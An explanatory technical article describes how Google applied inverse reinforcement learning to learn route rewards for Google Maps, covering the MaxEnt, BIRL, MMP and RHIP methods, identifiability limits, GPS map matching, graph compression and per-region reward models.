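# Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Google Maps Routes

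## Learning what drivers prefer from the routes they take

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people are trying to achieve from records of what they do. These methods search for a reward, or score, that would explain the observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) applied IRL to road navigation. The Google team used records of real trips to learn a reward for every segment of the world's road network, so that the route with the highest total reward would be the one people actually drive.

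### Why the fastest route is not enough

Drivers often don't take the fastest route. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, tracked residents of Minneapolis–St. Paul by GPS for eight to thirteen weeks and found that most did not choose the shortest path. In *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium* (2018), about 28% of recorded routes matched the quickest path completely, and about 38% matched it when a 10% difference was allowed. Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, put the usual range higher, at 40% to 60% of travellers. These figures presumably differ in part because the studies define a match differently and use different estimates of travel time. In Google's worldwide sample of driving trips, the route with the shortest predicted time matched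 the recorded route segment for segment 38.9% of the time.

Drivers also care about tolls, hills, safety, scenery and the state of the road surface. To account for such preferences, Google's baseline, ETA+penalties (ETA is the estimated time of arrival), added hand-tuned penalties to the predicted travel time for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. This raised the share of trips matched exactly to 42.8%.

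No single set of costs will explain all of those trips, because drivers have different preferences and the same driver doesn't always prefer the same route. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, asked 21 students who drove regularly in their city to choose among seven routes between two familiar points, under six conditions such as rush hour and fresh snow. No route got more than eight votes under any condition, and only six students chose the same route under every condition. At most two students under any condition preferred the route that Google Maps recommended at the time.

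### A trip as a decision problem

Suppose a driver lives on Mill Street and wants to reach a shop on Station Road. At the end of Mill Street, the driver can turn onto Church Lane, which is narrow and takes four minutes, or onto the bypass, which takes five. Both lead to Station Road, and the shop is another minute along it.

The road graph represents this small network as data. Each of its four states (or nodes) is a road segment, and each of its four edges is an allowed turn from one segment to the next. A Markov decision process (MDP) defines the driver's problem formally by specifying the states, the actions available in each, where each action leads, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next, so the options at the end of Mill Street are the same however the driver got there. The rules for moving are trivial on a road network,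 since a driver who chooses the turn onto the bypass always ends up there.

Every move has a reward of zero or less, so the reward acts as a penalty. If the reward is minus the travel time in minutes, it is −4 for the turn onto Church Lane, −5 for the turn onto the bypass, and −1 for the final turn on either route. The total is −5 by the lane and −6 by the bypass, so the lane is the better route. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance 20% for the lane and 80% for the bypass at the end of Mill Street. A planner that always picks the best route follows a policy whose probabilities are all zero or one.

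Suppose the recorded trip, or demonstration, follows the bypass. If only time mattered, the driver would have wasted a minute. An IRL algorithm treats the trip as evidence about the reward and looks for rewards that make the bypass the better route, perhaps by penalizing narrow roads. This approach relies heavily on the substantial assumption that the driver's choice reflects their preferences.

### One set of rewards for every destination

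Barnes and colleagues model the end of the trip by making the shop an absorbing state with zero reward, so a driver who arrives stays there and incurs no further penalty. A neighbour driving from Mill Street to a school across town can use the same roads and turns but has a different absorbing state, so the MDP is slightly different. Researchers call this kind of problem goal-conditioned.

The reward for driving down a road does not depend on the destination. The model can therefore learn one set of rewards from trips to many destinations and use it for any trip, changing only the end point.

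A policy has no such economy. The right turn at the end of Mill Street depends on where the driver is going, so a table of turns needs a separate entry for every destination. With *S* states and *A* actions in each, a table of rewards has *S* × *A* entries and a table of policies *S*² × *A*. Google's graph has about 200 million states, and after compression each has at most three actions:

- rewards: 2 × 10⁸ × 3 = 6 × 10⁸ entries
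- policies: (2 × 10⁸)² × 3 = 1.2 × 10¹⁷ entries

At four bytes an entry, the first table takes up 2.4 gigabytes and the second 480 petabytes. Data is an even tighter limit than storage. The team trained on 110 million trips, and a driving trip in the data averages about 100 segments, so they observed roughly ten billion turns. That is less than one observation for every ten million entries in the policy table.

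A neural network can represent a policy in far less space than a table, so these figures are the worst case. But the network would still need the destination as an input, and a server would have to run it at every step of every requested route, whereas Google can compute rewards once in advance. Ziebart and colleagues gave another reason to prefer costs in their work on taxi drivers. When a road becomes congested, its cost rises and other routes become more attractive without changing any other cost. In a model of turns, the same congestion can change the right choice at junctions miles away.

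### Why the learning is expensive

An IRL algorithm improves its rewards by gradient steps, each a small correction to the reward model's parameters. To work out which way to correct the reward for Church Lane, the algorithm predicts the route, or mixture of routes, that a driver with the current preferences would take, and compares it with the demonstration. Each correction changes the rewards, so the prediction has to be computed again. Most IRL methods therefore solve a whole planning problem at every gradient step, and training takes a great many steps.

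Barnes and colleagues point out that one could in principle treat the task as ordinary classification, with each possible route from origin to destination as a class and the recorded route as the correct label. But there are infinitely many routes, since a driver can always go round the block once more, so IRL methods use the structure of the MDP to avoid listing them.

Cutting the map into small pieces helps, but *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023), a post on Google's research blog, explained that the pieces can't be smaller than a metropolitan area because the algorithm has to consider all reasonable routes between the two ends of each trip. The average driving trip in the data is only 9.7 kilometres long, but the alternatives to it can range much more widely. If the edge of a piece ran along a river, a driver who chose the near bridge over the far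 one would seem to have had no choice, and the trip would carry no information about why the near bridge was better.

### What a recorded route leaves open

Even with unlimited computing power, the recorded trips would not be enough to determine the rewards uniquely. Suppose every driver on Mill Street takes the bypass, although Church Lane is a minute faster. This shows only that the lane has some drawback that matters more to drivers than a minute of travel time. A penalty of 1.1 minutes fits the record, and so does one of 30 minutes. Both lead to the same advice today, but if a queue adds two minutes to the bypass, a planner using the smaller penalty switches to the lane, while one using the larger penalty stays with the bypass.

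Other changes to the rewards do not affect any choice of route. For example, subtracting one from the reward for every move onto Church Lane and adding one to the reward for every move off it leaves the total for any trip through the lane unchanged. The total for a trip that starts or ends on the lane does change, but by the same amount for every route, so the best route stays the same. Doubling every reward in the network also leaves the best route unchanged. If every reward is zero, all routes tie, so any route is optimal.

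A split among drivers narrows down the possible rewards somewhat. If eight in ten take the bypass, a probabilistic model can convert that ratio into a difference in cost, but only after someone has assumed how random drivers' choices are. The more random the choices, the larger the difference needed to produce the same split. In practice, researchers add a convention to pick one answer. Kim and colleagues, for example, anchor their learned costs to average travel times. Other methods use the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the probability distribution over routes that assumes the least beyond the data. Such a convention makes the problem solvable, but it isn't evidence that the chosen rewards match what drivers actually prefer.

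Two sets of rewards that always produce the same routes are equally good for route planning. Problems start when someone reads the rewards as preferences, or uses them under conditions unlike those of the recorded trips. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of this field, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) insist that matching observed paths is different from recovering preferences.

A wrong model of how people choose does more damage. For example, eight drivers in ten might take the bypass because they don't know that Church Lane goes through. An algorithm that assumes drivers know every road will conclude that they dislike the lane, and it will still predict their routes well because they will keep taking the bypass. But a large part of a route planner's purpose is to tell people about roads they don't know, and a planner using these rewards would keep leaving the lane out of its suggestions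 to drivers who would be glad of it. Tran and colleagues list six possible explanations for a single detour around a toll road: sensitivity to price, a school deadline, lack of access to a vehicle, incomplete information, a gap in the GPS record, and congestion caused by other drivers. A sufficiently flexible reward can fit the detour whichever explanation is true.

Measuring predictive accuracy does little to catch this kind of error. Most of the hundred or so segments in an average trip have only one sensible continuation, so a model that is badly wrong about the driver's motives will still predict nearly every turn correctly. Its predictions may differ from those of a correct model at a single junction, which barely changes a score averaged over turns. A model that is right about the motives but wrong about some small detail can even score lower. More data will not always help either,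 because someone who takes the bypass out of habit, whatever the traffic, leaves the same record as someone who likes it.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions, for each of the standard models of behaviour, on how wrong the model of choice can be before the inferred rewards are wrong too. Applying these conditions to Google's trips would require knowing how drivers actually choose, which cannot be learned from the trips alone.

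### From control theory to Google Maps

The problem of inferring rewards from behaviour was studied before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kálmán asked when a given control system is optimal for some objective, which engineers came to call the problem of inverse optimal control. Economists later studied a version called structural estimation. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem for machine learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, so it was clear early on that many rewards can explain the same policy.

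In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) learned route preferences from the GPS traces of 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. They divided the traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. Their road graph had over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate or number of hard left turns, and learned one weight per count. They explicitly assumed that the weights do not depend on the destination.

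They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403:

| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, judged by road speed | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning (MMP) | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn model used in Bayesian IRL (BIRL) | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt) | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Learned weights predicted routes better than travel time did, but only modestly, and nearly half the trips still differed from the predicted route over more than a tenth of their length. The drivers were professionals who knew the city well, and Ziebart and colleagues expected ordinary drivers' routes to be somewhat harder to predict. They also simplified the learning by considering only a limited class of reasonably good paths. Barnes and colleagues rejected the similar shortcut of re-ranking the five or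 so routes that Google Maps already returns, because people often drove a route that was not among them.

Ziebart and colleagues believed at the time that theirs was the largest IRL problem yet attempted, measured by the amount of demonstrated data. Google's road graph has more than 600 times as many states. Eight researchers from Google Research, Google Maps and Google DeepMind posted a first version of the Google study in May 2023 and a revised one in September. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted it as a spotlight paper for 2024, under the title *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Route Optimization*. In the September version, the researchers called it the "largest instance" of IRL in a real-world setting, to the best of their knowledge. They changed this to "largest published study" in the final version, which is easier to defend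 because outsiders can't rule out a larger system that a company hasn't published.

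## How the algorithm learns from a single trip

Once an IRL algorithm has predicted how a driver would make a recorded trip, it raises the reward of each edge on the trip itself and lowers the reward of each edge in the prediction. The correction for an edge is proportional to

(number of times the recorded trip uses the edge) − (number of times the model expects a driver to use it)

An edge that appears equally often in both cancels out, so the corrections shrink as the predictions come to resemble the trips.

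Edges usually share parameters. If one parameter sets the penalty for narrow roads, the corrections for all narrow roads go into it, so a trip through one village changes the penalty for narrow roads in the next. Ziebart and colleagues showed that with the best weights for their 22 route counts, the average counts in the predicted trips equal those in the recorded trips. If drivers' true preferences are a weighted sum of the same counts, the predicted trips are on average as good for drivers as the recorded ones, even if the learned weights differ from the true ones.

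Barnes and colleagues describe this process as a game between two players. One chooses rewards that make the recorded trips outscore the predicted ones by as much as possible, and the other chooses a policy that reduces that difference. MMP, BIRL, MaxEnt and RHIP differ mainly in the kind of policy they allow.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a driver on road segment A wants to reach segment D, and the current rewards are as follows:

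| Route | Rewards of its edges | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A–B–D | −1, −1 | −2.0 |
| A–C–E–D | −1, −0.6, −0.6 | −2.2 |
| A–C–F–D | −1, −0.65, −0.65 | −2.3 |

The driver actually took A–C–E–D, which is only the second-best route under these rewards.

### Predicting one route or many

MMP predicts a single route, the best one under the current rewards. Here that is A–B–D, so the probability of turning to B at A is 1. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, developed the method for mobile robots, because people found it easier to show a robot a good path than to tune its costs by hand. In the version that Barnes and colleagues use, the algorithm adjusts the rewards to maximize

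r(recorded route) − max [r(route) + m(route)]

where r is a route's total reward, m is its margin, and the maximum is over all routes. Without the margin, setting every reward to zero would count as a perfect solution. The margin is a bonus for departing from the recorded trip, so the recorded route has to beat very different routes by more than it has to beat similar ones. The worked example leaves the margin out.

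MMP takes little compute because route planners find a single best route quickly, but it works poorly when drivers choose different routes for the same trip. Suppose there are only two routes, with equal margins, and the algorithm can adjust their rewards freely. The best fit makes the more popular route's reward higher by exactly the margin, whether 51% or 95% of drivers take it. MMP therefore learns which route is more popular but not by how much.

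BIRL gives every turn some probability. If v(s′) is the total reward of the best route from segment s′ to the destination, then the probability of a turn from s to s′ is

P(turn) ∝ exp(r(s, s′) + v(s′))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The best route that starts by turning to B totals −2.0 and the best that starts by turning to C totals −2.2, so the probability of turning to B is e^−2.0 / (e^−2.0 + e^−2.2), or 0.55. With only two routes, a 51–49 split now implies a gap in reward of 0.04, and a 95–5 split implies a gap of 2.9.

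These probabilities depend on the units of the rewards. If the rewards in the example are in minutes, converting them to seconds increases the gap from 0.2 to 12 and the odds in favour of B to about 160,000 to one. Researchers control this sensitivity with a setting called the temperature, and Barnes and colleagues tried three values of it for BIRL and MaxEnt.

MaxEnt assigns probabilities to whole routes:

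P(route) ∝ exp(r(route))

The three routes get probabilities of 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. A–B–D is still the most likely route, but at A the driver is more likely to turn to C than to B, because two of the three routes go through C. BIRL ignores the route through F when it computes the choice at A, because that route isn't the best one through C.

Ziebart and colleagues argued for MaxEnt with a similar example, in which three routes have the same reward and two of them share their first turn. BIRL gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while MaxEnt gives each a third. BIRL's probabilities for the same roads can also change if the driver makes the trip in reverse, because the routes then branch in different places.

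MaxEnt has the opposite weakness. If drivers regard parallel streets E and F as practically the same, the second street shouldn't make anyone much more likely to turn to C, but MaxEnt counts it as a separate option.

### The same formula in transport economics

Economists who study route choice developed the same model independently and call it recursive logit. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2019) explains that the model assumes the driver always picks the best available turn. The driver also weighs factors that the researcher can't see, which the model represents as a random term for each turn. If these terms are independent and follow the type I extreme value distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell, the driver's choices have exactly the probabilities that MaxEnt assigns.

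The two derivations treat randomness differently. In recursive logit, it represents what the driver knows but the researcher doesn't, while MaxEnt's probabilities follow from assuming as little as possible beyond the data. Tran and colleagues warn that the reward can mean different things in methods that share a formula.

The economists' version also makes the problem with parallel streets easier to diagnose. Routes that share roads probably share unseen advantages and drawbacks, so their random terms should not be independent. Economists have built models that allow for this, but they can be slow. Zimmermann and Frejinger list a study of cyclists on a network of 42,384 links in which recursive logit took one hour to fit and a version with correlated routes took 336 hours.

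### Adding up infinitely many routes

MaxEnt has to include every possible route, loops and all. It does this by repeating a calculation called a soft backup:

v(s) = log Σ exp(r(s, s′) + v(s′))

The sum covers every segment s′ that a driver can turn onto from s. An ordinary planner would keep only the largest term. In the example, the best route from C totals −1.2, but the soft value of C is log(e^−1.2 + e^−1.3), or −0.56, because a driver at C has two decent ways to continue.

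The original MaxEnt starts with a value of zero at the destination and minus infinity everywhere else. Each backup carries information one edge further from the destination, so on a large map the algorithm needs many backups before distant segments have usable values. In the small example, it takes three backups to get the right probabilities at A.

MaxEnt++, Barnes and colleagues' improved version of MaxEnt, starts with the total reward of the best route from each segment to the destination. Dijkstra's algorithm finds these totals with little computation by working outward from the destination, taking segments with the highest total reward first. MaxEnt++ then needs only two backups in the example. In the team's experiments, it trained 16% faster than MaxEnt with no loss of accuracy.

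The MaxEnt++ starting point is always at least as close to the answer as the original method's, which is 0. The answer for a segment is the sum of exp(r) over all routes to the destination. MaxEnt++ starts with exp(r) for the best route, which is one term in that sum and so can't exceed it. At A, MaxEnt++ starts at 0.14 and the answer is 0.35. The paper gives the MaxEnt++ starting point as a minimum over routes, but it should be a maximum. A route with enough loops can have an exp(r) arbitrarily close to zero, so the minimum would be useless as a starting point.

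There is also a connection to linear algebra. If z(s) = exp(v(s)), the soft backup becomes

z(s) = Σ exp(r(s, s′)) z(s′)

The algorithm repeatedly multiplies the list of z values by a fixed matrix whose entries are the exponentials of the edge rewards. This method, called power iteration, finds the matrix's dominant eigenvector, which is a list of values that the matrix only rescales, by the largest factor possible (the dominant eigenvalue). When MaxEnt works, that factor is 1 and the final values no longer change. MaxEnt++ saves time because power iteration takes fewer steps from a better starting point. Economists also solve the equations for z directly, as a linear system, but the alternative solvers that Barnes and colleagues tried did not help on large graphs.

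### When the sum is infinite

MaxEnt fails if the rewards are too close to zero. Suppose every junction offers three onward edges, each with reward r. Each extra edge triples the number of routes but multiplies each route's weight by e^r, so their combined weight changes by a factor of 3e^r. At r = −1.2 this factor is 0.90, so longer routes contribute less and less, and the total weight of all routes is finite. At r = −1 the factor is 1.10, so longer routes contribute more and more, the total is infinite, and the predicted driver never reaches the destination.

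On a general road graph, the corresponding factor is the dominant eigenvalue of the part of the matrix that excludes the destination. Barnes and colleagues proved that MaxEnt's loss, the measure of error it minimizes in training, is finite if this eigenvalue is below 1 and infinite if it is above 1. Their main text reverses the condition, stating that the problem begins when the eigenvalue "drops below" 1, but the proof in their appendix supports the condition given here.

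Ziebart and colleagues had already warned that the sum can diverge even if every reward is negative. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem in practice, when the loss spiked sharply as rewards approached zero. They managed it by carefully choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping conditions. Their appendix gives a quick safety check. The sum is finite if, for every segment, the values of exp(r) for its exits add up to less than 1. Many safe sets of rewards fail this check, because a single segment with a total of 1 or more is enough to fail it.

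Recursive logit has the same difficulty. *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models* (2022) notes that even choosing starting parameters that avoid the problem is hard. One remedy is to discount the later parts of a trip. Zimmermann and Frejinger say this guarantees a unique solution but changes what the learned utilities mean.

### Combining the methods in RHIP

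RHIP sums over routes near the recorded trip and uses the single best route further away. Given the current rewards, a recorded trip and a horizon H, it works as follows:

1. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the total reward of the best route from every segment to the destination. These totals are the starting values v(s).
2. RHIP performs H soft backups, v(s) = log Σ exp(r(s, s′) + v(s′)).
3. It converts the terms inside the last backup into turn probabilities, by dividing each exponential by the sum.
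4. From every segment on the recorded trip, it follows these probabilities for H steps and then takes the best route to the destination. It adds up the expected use of each edge. This is a roll-out.
5. It does a second roll-out in which the first step is always the turn that the driver actually took, which leaves one fewer probabilistic step.
6. It subtracts the edge counts in step 4 from those in step 5 and uses the differences to correct the reward model.

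At each point on the trip, RHIP compares two ways to continue. One takes the turn the driver took and then follows the algorithm's predictions, and the other follows the predictions from that point on.

With H = 0, no steps are probabilistic. Most of the predicted routes cancel between one point on the trip and the next, which leaves the recorded trip minus the best route from the origin. This is the MMP correction if the rewards include the margin. With H = 1, the driver chooses one turn probabilistically and then takes the best route, as in BIRL. With an infinite horizon, the backups converge to the MaxEnt values, and the correction becomes the recorded trip minus MaxEnt's expected edge counts. In the example, H = 2 gives the same correction because no route has more than two junctions with a choice.

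| | H = 0 (MMP) | H = 1 (BIRL) | H = 2 or more (MaxEnt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of turning to B at A | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Correction to A–C | +1 | +0.55 | +0.39 |
| Correction to C–E and E–D | +1 | +1.02 | +0.68 |
| Correction to A–B and B–D | −1 | −0.55 | −0.39 |
| Correction to C–F and F–D | 0 | −0.48 | −0.29 |

MMP does not adjust the route through F because it compares the trip only with A–B–D. BIRL corrects C–E by more than 1 because that edge gains from both the driver's choice at A and the choice at C.

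When the horizon H is between 1 and infinity, the correction generally only approximates the gradient of the likelihood of the recorded turns. RHIP uses the same turn probabilities for all H steps, whereas the exact gradient would use probabilities computed with one fewer backup at each successive step.

A finite horizon also prevents the infinite sums. The best-route totals are finite and stay finite after a limited number of backups, and every predicted driver eventually switches to a route that reaches the destination.

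*Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (MacGlashan and Littman, 2015) had already used a limited horizon to reduce the computation IRL needs. Its method gives everything beyond the horizon a value of zero, so a driver whose destination is further away has no reason to head towards it. The learned rewards have to make up for this by including local hints about which way to go. In a test on a 30-by-30 grid, training took 1.7 seconds with a six-step horizon and 8.0 seconds with a horizon long enough to reach the goal. The simulated agent with the shorter horizon still reached the goal in all three test cases, but it hit four obstacles, while the agent with the long horizon hit none. In RHIP, the best-route values carry information about the destination all the way back, so the rewards don't need such hints. This is important for Google because it uses one set of rewards for every destination.

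### Why a horizon of ten worked best

When Barnes and colleagues compared different horizons, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than MaxEnt. It trained faster because it uses fewer probabilistic steps, which take the most computation. Its accuracy is more surprising, since ten segments cover only a kilometre or so of an average driving trip.

The researchers hypothesize that RHIP is a better model of how people plan, because drivers may consider many nearby options and only approximate the rest of the route. Barnes compared this to planning the next hour in detail while having only a rough idea of life in five years.

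This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In the team's trials on driving routes, the best RHIP model exactly matched only 0.23 percentage points more trips than the best MaxEnt model. A gap this small could have other causes. For example, RHIP might have trained better because it avoids MaxEnt's loss spikes, or gained from giving less weight to large numbers of nearly identical routes.

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer another explanation for why short horizons can help. They proved a bound on the learner's error with two parts. One grows with the horizon, because a longer horizon allows more complex policies, which can fit chance patterns in a small dataset. The other shrinks as the horizon approaches the demonstrator's. An intermediate horizon can therefore work best even if the demonstrator plans all the way to the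 end. It's unclear how far this applies to RHIP, which gives distant rewards full weight and changes only how it predicts the distant part of the route. Google's dataset was also large, although many minor roads presumably appear in few trips.

Simulations can check whether RHIP would detect a planning horizon if drivers had one. econirl's *RHIP recovers the demonstrator’s planning horizon*, part of the documentation for a software package that reimplements the method, describes such a test on a network of 25 nodes. The simulated travellers planned probabilistically for one, two or three steps and then followed the best route. RHIP matched their behaviour most closely when H equalled the true number of steps. For travellers who looked two steps ahead, the error in the turn probabilities was 0.013 at H = 2, against 0.052 at H = 0 and 0.042 with an infinite horizon. In a separate simulation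 on 150 nodes, which econirl's *RHIP* reports, the error fell as the horizon grew and was lowest with an infinite horizon. The best horizon therefore depends on the travellers. Those in the first test were simulated to plan exactly as RHIP assumes, so the results are not evidence that real drivers plan that way.

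## Training on the world's road network and serving routes

To run RHIP on real trips, Barnes and colleagues had to turn GPS traces into routes on the road graph and then make planning efficient enough to repeat for 110 million routes.

### From GPS traces to demonstrations

The trips come from people navigating with Google Maps, and Google removed identifying details from the trips. According to Google's *How navigation data makes Maps better for everyone*, the app collects data from shortly after the driver taps Start until arrival. The data includes GPS positions, the route taken and readings from sensors such as the phone's barometer. Navigation trips suit IRL because the algorithm needs a destination to plan a route, and the driver has already given the app one.

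GPS error can easily be large enough to put a car on a parallel road. *Map Matching with Travel Time Constraints*, by Krumm, Letchner and Horvitz, reports that matching each point to the nearest road often fails. Their algorithm looks for a sequence of road segments that fits all the points and that a car could drive in the time between them. It uses a hidden Markov model, in which the car's true road segment is a hidden state and each GPS point is a noisy measurement of it. If a service road runs beside a bypass and one point in ten falls on the service road, nearest-road matching has the car leave the bypass and return within seconds. The hidden Markov model assigns a higher probability to the car staying on the bypass and that point being wrong.

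Barnes and colleagues also matched their trips with a hidden Markov model. The method needs frequent GPS readings, and *Hidden Markov Map Matching Through Noise and Sparseness* (Newson and Krumm, 2009) showed how its accuracy falls as the readings become sparser. Matching errors harm training because IRL treats the matched route as the driver's choice. If a trip is wrongly matched to a service road, training makes that road more attractive. Tran and colleagues recommend considering all the routes that could have produced the GPS points, instead of treating one match as correct.

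The team then removed trips that contained loops, had poor GPS quality or were unusually long, with help from experts who had curated routing databases for at least five years. A loop often means the driver missed a turn or was looking for parking, so it is weak evidence of the route they preferred. But the filter may also remove deliberate choices, such as going round the block to avoid a difficult left turn.

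The filters make it easier to defend the assumption behind the approach. *Naturalistic Routing Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier description of the technique by Hartert, Barnes and Abueg, relied on the principle that users as a group tend to travel on optimal routes. Barnes and colleagues accept that some bad trips get through the filters and that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what drivers want.

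The trips span two weeks, and the team split them evenly by date into training and evaluation sets. With a random split, trips affected by the same one-day road closure could end up in both sets, and a model would score better by memorising the closure. Splitting by date reduces this problem, but if roadworks lasted the whole two weeks, drivers would still appear to dislike the road permanently. Besides the 110 million training trips, the team used 10 million for validation. The average drive took 13.3 minutes. A separate, much smaller dataset covers two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters, for which Google Maps offers navigation in fewer places. Their average trip covered 3.0 kilometres and 47.4 segments, about a third of the distance and half the segments of an average drive.

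### One model for each region

The world's road graph is too big for the fast memory of the training chips, so the team divided it into regions that don't overlap, such as Zurich and Abidjan. They trained a separate reward model for each region, an arrangement called a sparse mixture of experts. Each trip belongs to one region, so the models can train in parallel without exchanging information. After training, every edge gets its reward from the model for its region.

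The regions range from about 200,000 to 1.6 million states. Accuracy hardly depended on size, but smaller regions trained much faster, so Barnes and colleagues suggest that regions of more equal size would spread the work better.

Training a separate model for each region has two drawbacks. First, a region with few trips can't benefit from data collected elsewhere, although the researchers expect little gain from sharing because they have so many trips. Second, the models may be inconsistent on long routes that cross several regions. If drivers in one region choose more erratically, its model may learn smaller penalties overall, and a planner comparing two long routes would then favour the one through that region. Starting every model from the same baseline presumably limits this effect.

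To find out how much regions differ, the team took models trained in five cities and tested each of them in all five. The table gives the change in accuracy, in per cent, compared with the model trained in the test city itself:

| Trained in | Tested in Barcelona | Enschede | Nottingham | Strasbourg | Syracuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 0.0 | −6.0 | −2.8 | −3.7 | −9.1 |
| Enschede | −1.5 | 0.0 | −1.7 | −3.8 | −3.1 |
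| Nottingham | +0.4 | −2.8 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −4.4 |
| Strasbourg | +0.4 | −3.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −2.5 |
| Syracuse | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −2.7 | 0.0 |

Models trained in another area did worse than local models in 18 of the 20 cases, and by 2.5% on average across all 20. Barnes and colleagues concluded that preferences differ from place to place and rejected the idea of training a model in one small area and deploying it worldwide.

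The losses were uneven, however. Barcelona's model lost 9.1% in Syracuse, while Syracuse's model lost only 0.2% in Barcelona. Different driver preferences alone would probably cause a noticeable loss in both directions. Perhaps Barcelona has few roads of some kinds that are common in Syracuse, so its model never learned drivers' preferences about them. Tran and colleagues warn that a learned reward can also reflect a city's road layout, congestion and GPS errors, none of which are preferences. The test covers four cities in western Europe and one in the United States, so it doesn't measure how much a model from Strasbourg would lose in Lagos.

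### Making the graph smaller

The training software stores the graph as a table with one row per node and one column per exit. Every row must have enough cells for the node with the most exits, so most rows contain empty cells. The team shrank the table in two ways.

Splitting divides a node with many exits into two nodes with fewer:

- before: A → B, C, D, E, F
- after: A → B, C, A*, and A* → D, E, F

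The link from A to the extra node A* has zero reward, so every route's total reward stays the same. With A* added, the table has one more row and two fewer columns.

Merging removes a node that has only one exit, since a driver there has nothing to decide:

- before: P → Q → R
- after: P → R

The new edge gets the sum of the two old edges' features, such as their lengths and travel times. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the new edge's reward equals the sum of the old edges' rewards. This isn't guaranteed if the reward is computed by a neural network. For example, if speed limits entered the network as plain numbers, two consecutive segments with a limit of 30 would become one edge with a limit of 60.

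Barnes and colleagues measured the effect in their test cities:

| Compression | Nodes | Most exits per node | Table entries | Training steps per second | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 124,402 | 4.9 | 610,000 | 0.373 | 45.4% |
| Splitting | 125,278 | 3.0 | 376,000 | 0.412 | 45.5% |
| Merging | 84,069 | 4.9 | 412,000 | 0.843 | 45.5% |
| Both | 84,944 | 3.0 | 255,000 | 0.993 | 45.5% |

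The figure of 4.9 exits is presumably an average over cities. Together, the two methods cut the number of table entries by 58% and made training 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on accuracy. Splitting removed more entries than merging did, but merging accounts for most of the gain in speed, probably because it also reduces the number of steps simulated drivers need to reach their destinations. Merging also lets RHIP's ten probabilistic steps reach further along the road.

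A format that stores only the real edges would avoid empty cells, but it was 50 times slower when the team tried it on the road network of Bekasi, Indonesia. The chips are built to do the same operation on large regular blocks of numbers, so processing some empty cells is faster than looking up each edge individually.

### Three reward models

A reward model computes the reward for each edge from inputs that include predicted travel time, distance, surface condition, speed limit, road type and whether the road's name changes. The travel times are fixed estimates from historical traffic because engineering constraints kept the team from using Google's more advanced predictions.

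The simplest model is linear and learns one weight per feature in each region, or about 3,900 weights worldwide. The second is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 18 units, which can learn how features combine, for instance that a rough surface matters more on a fast road. Across all regions, these networks have 144,000 parameters. The world was probably divided into about 195 regions, since that number, with 20 inputs per region, gives both totals.

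The third model has a separate parameter for every edge, 360 million in all. It can learn that drivers avoid a particular road even if the reason isn't in Google's data. But it could also memorize a few odd trips on a quiet road, so the training objective includes L1 regularization, a small penalty proportional to the size of each parameter. This keeps a parameter at zero unless the trips push it away consistently enough to outweigh the penalty. For the worldwide model, the team added the network's output to the edge parameters.

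All three models started from the ETA+penalties baseline. The linear model and the network began with rewards within about 2% of the baseline's, and the edge parameters began at zero. Training therefore improved a route planner that already worked, and a road that nobody drove on during the two weeks could still get a sensible reward from its features. The team also kept every reward at zero or below, because if a loop of roads had a positive reward, the best plan would be to drive round it forever.

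### A gate in Nottingham

The edge parameters were useful for finding mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private property because it had a large gate, which suggested that the road might sometimes be closed. Google Maps therefore sent drivers on a detour along a narrow road. But the gate was almost never closed, and recorded trips showed drivers regularly using the gated road without trouble. After training, the model had a large positive reward on the gated segment and recommended the direct route, as Barnes described in the blog post.

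Judging by how the models fit together, the positive reward is probably only the edge's own correction to the baseline, so it need not break the rule that rewards are never above zero. For example, if the baseline gives the segment −10 for being private and the edge parameter adds 8, the total is −2, which is a much smaller penalty than the detour's.

In Spokane, Washington, the map had the opposite error, showing a road as drivable although flexible posts blocked it. The model learned a large negative reward for the road, which sent drivers through the proper drive-through lane instead. The case in Syracuse, New York, resembles the one in Nottingham, except that the road really is closed occasionally. The direct road is the better suggestion on most days because the alternative winds through back roads and parking lots, but with a fixed reward the planner can't distinguish those days from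 the days when the road is closed.

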